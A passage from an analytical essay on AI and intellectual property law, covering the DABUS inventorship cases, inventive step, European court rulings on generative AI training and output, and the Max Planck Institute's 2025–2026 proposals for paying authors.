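In its March 2026 report the government proposed removing the rule because it had found minimal evidence that anyone used it. It also doubted that there is a market failure when AI output costs so little to produce. In the online survey, 78% of those who answered the questions about the rule opposed keeping it, but fewer than half of all respondents answered them, and many came from the creative industries. OpenAI said that removal would not affect it, since it claims no copyright in its systems' output. However, 41% of those who answered a question about their own organisation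 expected removal to harm it, though only about a third of respondents answered.

The rule stays in force until Parliament repeals it. Committee chair Caroline Dinenage wrote in a letter to the minister dated 13 October that the government had not yet set out what regulatory action it would take on AI and copyright (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

So little sign of use in nearly forty years gives claim 22 some support. For most of that time, though, computers generated little that anyone wanted to copy, so the real test has lasted only a few years. Shtefan points out that generative AI attracted 25.2 billion dollars of investment in 2023, nearly nine times as much as in 2022, although most countries didn't protect its output. The UK government likewise observed that the United States and China attract more AI investment than Britain, even though they have no special rule. China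 is a poor example, because its courts have granted copyright in some AI-generated images. The figures suggest that developers will build AI systems without a right in the output. They are weaker evidence about a firm that spends heavily on one particular result, such as the drug company above.

### DABUS and the concept of inventor

In claim 24, Drexl and colleagues wrote that the use of AI as a tool does not challenge the concept of inventor. People still had to put the problem into a form that a computer could process, choose the data, define what the system should optimise, select or adapt the algorithm, and interpret the results. They did not see the random starting weights of a neural network as a sign of independence, because an ordinary program generates the random numbers. They argued that the computer is a tool like any other as long as a person conceives the overall computation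 and specifies how to carry it out.

The DABUS applications were meant to show the opposite. DABUS, short for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience", is a system of neural networks built by the American computer scientist Stephen Thaler. He filed for patents on a food container and a flashing warning light, named DABUS as the inventor, and claimed the patents himself as the system's owner. South Africa granted one in July 2021 without examining whether the invention qualified for a patent.

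On 30 July 2021 Judge Beach held that an AI system can be an inventor under Australian law. He reasoned that "inventor" is an agent noun, like "dishwasher", and can describe a thing as well as a person. He also said that machines were already producing patentable results for which no human could sensibly count as the inventor, and that nothing in the Patents Act ruled out an AI inventor.

In their reply of 7 September, Kim and colleagues rejected all three arguments. They pointed out that the same suffix is used for tools, and nobody would name a research tool as an inventor. The judge had cited legal scholars but no verified example for his claim about existing machines. He had also called DABUS only "semi-autonomous", without explaining the term. They argued that the Act's drafters could not have imagined machine inventors, so their silence didn't amount to permission.

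They also objected to the judge's reasoning that Thaler owned the inventions because he owned, programmed and operated DABUS. They warned that, by this reasoning, Thaler could claim whatever anyone made with DABUS, even if they used it only as a tool. A laboratory that used somebody else's AI system might then lose its invention to the system's owner. For them, the more fundamental question was whether inventions made without human input should get patents at all, which is the question in claim 22 applied to patents.

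The Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia reversed the ruling in April 2022, and the High Court refused a further appeal that November. In the United States, the Supreme Court declined in April 2023 to review a decision that inventors must be human. The UK Supreme Court also concluded that inventors must be human in December 2023, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice followed in June 2024. In September 2026, Singh, Sareen and Joshi found in *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* that patent law in the United States, the EU and India still required a human inventor.

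These rulings support the Institute's conclusion more than its view of the technology. The British judges were interpreting a statute and took it as given that DABUS had made the inventions. They said the case might have gone differently if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a tool. The German court allowed roughly that, letting him name himself as the inventor and add that he had prompted DABUS to produce the invention. This partly answers Abbott's worry about concealment, because an applicant can be open about the AI's role and still get a patent if a person contributed enough.

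### Inventive step and designs

The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition has since argued that the patent debate should move from inventorship to inventive step. To meet that requirement, an invention must not be obvious to the skilled person, an imaginary practitioner with average ability and standard tools. If AI becomes one of those tools, more inventions become obvious. Inventorship is a problem only where no human qualifies as the inventor, but a change in the skilled person's abilities affects every application in the field.

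Suppose a company applies for a patent on a corrosion-resistant alloy that its engineers found by screening 100,000 compositions with a neural network. The European Patent Office asks whether a skilled person *would* have arrived at that alloy, given the known alternatives and the problem to solve. Any competent team might have found the same composition if the network was trained on public data, but probably nobody else would have if it was trained on ten years of the company's own unpublished tests.

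In claim 25, Drexl and colleagues explained why an examiner may struggle to tell these cases apart. The examiner can hardly know which data a skilled person could have obtained or would have chosen. Often the network also contributes only one step, producing numbers that people still have to turn into an alloy or a machine. Drexl and colleagues suggested that the skilled person could be a team that includes a data scientist, but admitted that "average" skill is hard to define when AI changes so quickly. They listed this claim only as "likely" and asked for more research. Abbott, whose position is closer to theirs here than on inventorship, has made a bolder version of the argument, in which inventive machines eventually become the standard and nearly everything becomes obvious.

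Designs raise fewer problems (claim 26). The tests for protection are objective, mainly whether the design is new, and anyone can register one. If a chair's shape has no human designer, nobody can demand credit for it, so the authors saw no practical problem. This is slightly at odds with claim 22, since a firm can get up to 25 years of protection for AI-generated output without anyone having shown a market failure. The authors acknowledged that AI might prompt a rethink of the human designer's role in design law, but only as a matter of theory.

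### An algorithm found without human input

Drexl and colleagues based claim 24 on the technology of 2021. They wrote that the idea that a person merely states the goal and the AI works out how to reach it was indefensible, and that AI's future capabilities were unclear.

In October 2026 an AI model did something very close to this in mathematics. The problem, 3-SAT, asks whether a set of yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each of which can be met in three ways. Computer scientists widely believed that the worst-case time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic (2026) disproved this with a faster method in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal model found the core algorithm on 16 October with "no human input", using 14 million output tokens (fragments of text). Anthropic's researchers then worked with the model on the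 presentation.

Nobody told the model how to solve the problem, so the case meets the description of autonomy that the statement had dismissed. People had still built and trained the model, and mathematicians had formulated the problem decades earlier. Kim and colleagues used a stricter standard in September 2021, writing that autonomy implies self-determination. A model that solves a problem somebody else posed might fail that standard. But inventorship in patent law depends on who conceived the solution, and here no human conceived the core of it.

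The algorithm raises no question of inventorship, because European patent law excludes mathematical methods as such. Inventing a physical device may also require laboratory work that people still direct. But the example undermines the general premise that AI cannot find a solution on its own. Claim 24 remains plausible for AI that people use as a tool, but it may no longer cover every case.

Claim 22 doesn't depend on that premise. If a person always contributes enough to count as the author or inventor, a new right would have nothing to protect. If AI does create something on its own, no human creator deserves the right, and supporters of the right still have to show a market failure. Greater autonomy mainly makes the question come up more often. A drug company whose model finds a molecule unaided may have no inventor to name. If the company then abandoned the trials because rivals could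 copy the drug, that would be the kind of evidence of market failure that Drexl and colleagues found missing in 2021.

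## Generative AI and the Institute's later proposals, 2022 to 2026

The statement most clearly influenced the Institute's own research. In a later account of the project, the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition described it as a stocktaking exercise and repeated only a handful of the statement's 26 claims, including that a new right in AI output would need a robust justification and that the EU should re-evaluate its copyright exceptions. Doctoral researchers took up some of the open questions. Kateryna Militsyna looked for a way to distinguish output that copyright protects from output that it doesn't, and two others worked on mandatory access to training data and on payment for AI output.

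Influence on legislators is harder to show. In its resolution of 10 March, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, the European Parliament (2026) cited WIPO's revised issues paper and a 2025 report by the EU Intellectual Property Office, but not the statement. The omission means little, since Parliament cited almost exclusively laws and official documents.

### Imitation and substitution

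OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about a year and a half after the statement. Neural networks that generate content already existed, but now anyone could produce a passable article or picture in seconds for almost nothing. In 2021 the Institute had worried mainly about developers who couldn't get enough data, but now the people whose work supplied that data also had to compete with the output of systems trained on it.

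Copyright stops imitation, which is selling copies of an existing work, but allows substitution, which is offering a different work that meets the same need. A publisher that can't reprint a rival's crime novel has to commission its own, so readers get two novels. In *KI-Nutzung und Kreative*, a talk given on 14 November 2025, Drexl (2025) argued that generative AI upsets this arrangement. Suppose a magazine used to pay an illustrator 300 euros for a picture and now generates one for a few cents. If the new picture doesn't copy anyone's expression, the illustrator loses the commission and has no claim against anyone.

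Losing customers to a cheaper product is normally just competition, so Drexl needed a reason to treat this case differently. One of his reasons is that AI depends on human creativity. The Max Planck Society's *How journalism can survive in the age of AI* summarises the argument that models trained too heavily on AI output make more and more errors and may eventually collapse. This seems the weaker reason, because developers already train models successfully on AI-generated material that they have checked or filtered, and the existing stock of human works doesn't disappear. The argument is strongest for news, because a model can't infer yesterday's events from old text.

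His other reason is that democracy needs human thought, and especially journalists who investigate people in power. This argument is persuasive for journalism but much less so for stock photographs or advertising jingles. For the press, Drexl also suggested a household levy like the German broadcasting fee. Voters would decide every year which publishers get the money, and a publisher would qualify only if it met quality standards and spent a minimum share of its budget on journalists. According to heise online's *Legal scholars*, the idea is not new, but nobody has tried to implement it.

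### What copyright reaches

Three days before Drexl's talk, a Munich court had ruled on a clear case of imitation. GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine songs in response to simple prompts. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) explains in *AI and Copyright* that the court found infringement both in ChatGPT's answers, which contained the lyrics, and in the models, which had memorised them. For the models, it was enough that training had set the weights so that a prompt could reproduce the lyrics, even if nobody could find a separate copy of a song inside.

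The court also refused to apply the mining exception, because the exception permits copying for analysis, not for storage. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judges thought this so clear that they saw no need to refer the question to the Court of Justice. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that they ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to Hitz's *The Show is Over (for the Time Being)* (2026), and the appeal was still pending in June 2026.

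On 31 July 2026 the same court ruled for GEMA against Suno, a company whose AI system generates music. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to an MP3 file because both store music, though imperfectly. Suno had trained its model in the United States, so the court applied American law to the training and found that it also infringed copyright. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reported that Suno has to pay damages.

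Other courts have been more generous to developers. In December 2025 the Hamburg Higher Regional Court held that the mining exception covered LAION, an association that had downloaded photographs to build a dataset for AI training. The photographer who sued had opted out through the picture agency's terms of use, but the court decided that this opt-out was not machine-readable because it was written in ordinary prose. He then appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which scheduled a hearing for September 2026.

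The EU's Court of Justice has yet to decide its first case on generative AI, which a Hungarian publisher, Like Company, brought against Google over the Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Szpunar, the Court's adviser in the case, recommended rejecting the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He discussed training anyway. His headings indicate that he considers it a form of reproduction, but thinks applying the mining exception to it would not unreasonably prejudice right holders. He took a stricter view of chatbots that fetch news articles in real time to answer a question, concluding that this can infringe the related right of press publishers in some circumstances (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General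 ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

The opinion doesn't bind the Court. If the judges eventually adopt his view of training, authors whose works are freely accessible will have no claim for it unless they opted out effectively. Even the Munich rulings do little for the illustrator in the example above. Most of the infringements found in those cases depend on a model outputting a recognisable work, which developers try to prevent and which Drexl thinks happens relatively rarely. In the Suno case, the Munich court also treated copying for training as an infringement in itself, but that helps only authors whose works the developer copied, and it doesn't make the lost commission unlawful.

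### Four ways to pay authors

Drexl saw further problems with relying on existing law. An injunction stops the use of works, but no one receives any payment, and AI development may be delayed. The Court of Justice requires licence fees to be reasonably related to economic value, which in Drexl's view limits the fees to cases where the output reproduces a work. European copyright may not apply to a model trained abroad. Exclusive rights often belong to publishers and producers, who use AI themselves and don't necessarily pass licence income on to authors.

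He compared four options. The first, an extended collective licence, lets a collecting society license works on behalf of all rightsholders in a field, including non-members who haven't opted out.

| Option | Who gets the money | Does it reach models trained abroad? | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extended collective licences for existing rights | Whoever holds the rights | Not reliably | Authors may get little |
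| A copyright exception for AI development, with payment for that use | Authors | Not reliably | Developers can avoid it by training elsewhere |
| The same exception, with payment for distributing the AI system | Authors | Yes | The payment doesn't properly compensate for the permitted copying |
| A separate claim to a share of AI revenue, combined with an exception | Authors | Yes | It needs changes to EU copyright and collecting society law |

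The third option would let a company that trains a model in Germany but sells it only in America use the exception and pay nothing. Drexl's preferred fourth option seems to have the same gap, since it charges commercial providers and operators for making AI output possible within the country. But he presents that payment as benefit sharing, a fair share for authors in a market that depends on them, rather than as compensation for copying. It therefore doesn't matter whether an author's work was in the training data or whether the output copies anything.

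Collecting societies could distribute the money as a surcharge on what they already pay. Suppose a translator receives 500 euros a year from her society for a novel published in 2024. A 10% surcharge would give her another 50 euros in each of the five years after publication. She wouldn't have to negotiate with developers or prove that any of them had used the novel, which is often impossible. Authors whose works no developer used would also benefit, because they face the same competition.

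The surcharge rewards people who keep publishing, which suits the aim of encouraging new work, but it compensates poorly for displacement. A translator who stops getting commissions would receive nothing after the five years.

Like Drexl, the legal scholar Katharina de la Durantaye argued that substitution often involves no act that copyright covers, and proposed a levy based on AI companies' revenue. Her levy would go to right holders, whereas Drexl would pay only authors and make their claim non-transferable, so that publishers couldn't acquire it by contract.

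### What Parliament and the Institute proposed in 2026

In its March 2026 resolution, Parliament wanted right holders to keep control over the use of their works in training. It asked for rules to help a licensing market work, with voluntary collective licences for each sector, and insisted that right holders remain free to refuse. It wanted the EU Intellectual Property Office to manage a list of opt-outs. Providers would have to disclose the protected works they had used, and if they didn't, courts would presume they had used the claimant's work unless they proved otherwise. Parliament also wanted EU copyright law to apply to every model on the EU market, wherever the developer had trained it.

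Parliament asked the Commission to look for a way to pay for past uses, but opposed any global licence for training in return for a flat-rate payment. It was much clearer about AI output than in 2020, saying that content fully generated by AI should remain ineligible for copyright if it doesn't meet the usual criteria, and that its public domain status should be clearly determined. This is very close to claim 22, because public domain status would also be hard to reconcile with a new related right.

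The European Commission (2026) then asked for evidence by 25 June on its review of the 2019 copyright directive and on a possible new copyright law. A proposal could follow in early 2027, according to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026). In May, Drexl had published a paper calling for a balance between authors' livelihoods and incentives for AI development. He, Militsyna and Gil Dagan submitted a position statement for the Institute on the last day of the consultation.

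*Who Gets Paid When AI Writes and Draws?* (2026) summarises the two main proposals of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition. The first is that the law should allow developers to train on freely accessible internet content if they pay fair compensation. For other content, such as a newspaper archive behind a paywall, the Institute recommends voluntary licences, which right holders could grant individually or through a collecting society. The second is that anyone who earns revenue from distributing AI-generated texts, images or music should share it fairly with creators.

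This combines payment for training, which resembles Drexl's second option from 2025, with the revenue share he preferred. Who would pay also seems to have changed. In 2025 Drexl wanted to charge the commercial providers and operators of AI systems. The 2026 wording could also cover a publisher that sells books with AI-generated pictures. Such a publisher would have a reason to pass the pictures off as human work, while a company selling access to an image generator can hardly hide what it sells.

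*The Authorship Conundrum Caused by GenAI Output* (2026), a research paper from the Institute, starts from the premises that generated content has become practically indistinguishable from human work and that copyright should protect only human creativity. The difficulty of telling them apart arose before a Frankfurt court in December 2025, when the defendants in a dispute over song lyrics argued that an AI system had written the lyrics. The court held that if a defendant gives concrete indications of AI use, the claimant has to explain in detail how the work was created. The claimant, a songwriter, did so and won, but an appeal is pending.

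The June statement also discusses prompting, but the Institute's summary gives no conclusion on it. Claim 21 had likewise left open how much human guidance is enough. In February 2026 the Munich Local Court considered three logos that a man had generated with detailed prompts. Morgan Lewis reports that the court would protect AI output if the prompts largely determine the result, and that the creative input can build up over several prompts. Choosing one of several suggestions isn't enough. The court refused to protect the logos because the software had made the decisive creative choices.

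### Replies from industry and authors

Industry groups rejected compulsory payments of this kind. In *Update on AI & Copyright?* (2026), the German digital industry association Bitkom defended the existing mining exception and its opt-out. It argued that copyright protects expression, not the patterns a model finds across many works, so a general duty to pay for training would extend copyright too far. It also expected such a duty to burden small firms, drive training out of Europe and lead developers to avoid whole classes of works that require a licence.

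The last two objections apply much less to a revenue share than to payment for training. A provider that earns money in Europe would owe the share regardless of where, or on what, it had trained the model. It could avoid the share only by staying out of the European market, which would harm European users, but that is a different problem from the ones the two objections raise. The argument about expression doesn't refute Drexl either, since he accepts that most AI output copies nothing. It does show that he needs a justification separate from the ordinary one for copyright.

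Bitkom's point that the money would achieve little when spread over many authors is harder to answer. If a levy raised 400 million euros a year and collecting societies divided it equally among two million authors, each would get 200 euros a year, which wouldn't keep anyone in a profession. A larger levy might be enough, as might one paid out only to the hardest-hit professions. In his talk, Drexl raised the possibility of treating professions differently, but he gave no rate.

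*Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026), by the American think tank ITIF, warns that compulsory collective licensing would mostly enrich large collecting societies and media groups and would crowd out voluntary deals. Drexl's design partly answers the first objection by excluding publishers. The second objection has some force against the Institute's paid permission for training, because a developer that may use a newspaper's open articles by law has less reason to negotiate for them. It would still need a deal for the paid archive.

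Authors' groups liked the Institute's proposed payments more than the permission to use works for AI training. Initiative Urheberrecht, which represents German organisations with more than 140,000 creators and performers, opposes new exceptions for AI training in its *Call for Evidence on EU Copyright Rules* (2026) and wants individual licensing wherever practicable. It reports that many illustrators and composers don't want AI developers to use their works at all, an objection that payment wouldn't resolve. The Institute's paid permission would presumably prevent them from refusing, at least for works freely accessible online.

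The group's position on payment is close to Drexl's. It wants authors to have a right to payment that they can't sign away, because many have already transferred their exclusive rights to producers or publishers and have nothing left to license. It also wants payments for output to rise with the harm a service does to human creators, measured by the service's output volume or revenue. A service that analyses contracts would pay relatively little and a music generator much more. This is better targeted than a uniform levy, but somebody would have to estimate how many human commissions each service replaces.

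GESAC (2026), which represents authors' societies across Europe, also called for EU legislation on generative AI. It opposed extending copyright exceptions to new uses and preferred collective licences for research access.

### Whether the revenue share departs from claim 22

The Institute's 2026 position on access to data mostly extends its 2021 position. The idea behind claim 7 was that rightholders should receive money instead of an injunction. The 2026 position would apply this idea to all freely accessible content by permitting training in return for payment, and developers would know the rule before they start. The 2021 statement contained little about how authors would earn a living.

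The revenue share doesn't contradict the wording of claim 22. Under the 2026 proposal, nobody could forbid the copying of an AI-generated picture, the firm that generated it would get no protection, and the money would go to human authors. If anything, the two positions reinforce each other, since withholding a new exclusive right avoids making AI output more profitable and a levy makes it slightly less so.

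The reasoning behind claim 22 is more of a problem, because it requires anyone who wants a new right to show a market failure first. Cheap competition isn't a market failure in itself. The best argument that a market failure exists is that human authors provide benefits nobody pays them for, such as new training material and a press that holds governments to account. Each AI company gains from those benefits but has little reason to pay for them alone, so the market may supply too few.

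That is a standard economic argument, and a payment right is a milder intervention than a right to forbid use. But Drexl's case rests largely on what could happen if authors were driven out. Initiative Urheberrecht reports that correcting machine translations at much lower rates is replacing translation as a profession. This shows a loss of income, but not yet a shortage of good translations. By the standard of its 2021 statement, the Institute would need evidence that people are creating less of what AI developers and the public need, and that a levy would reverse the decline.
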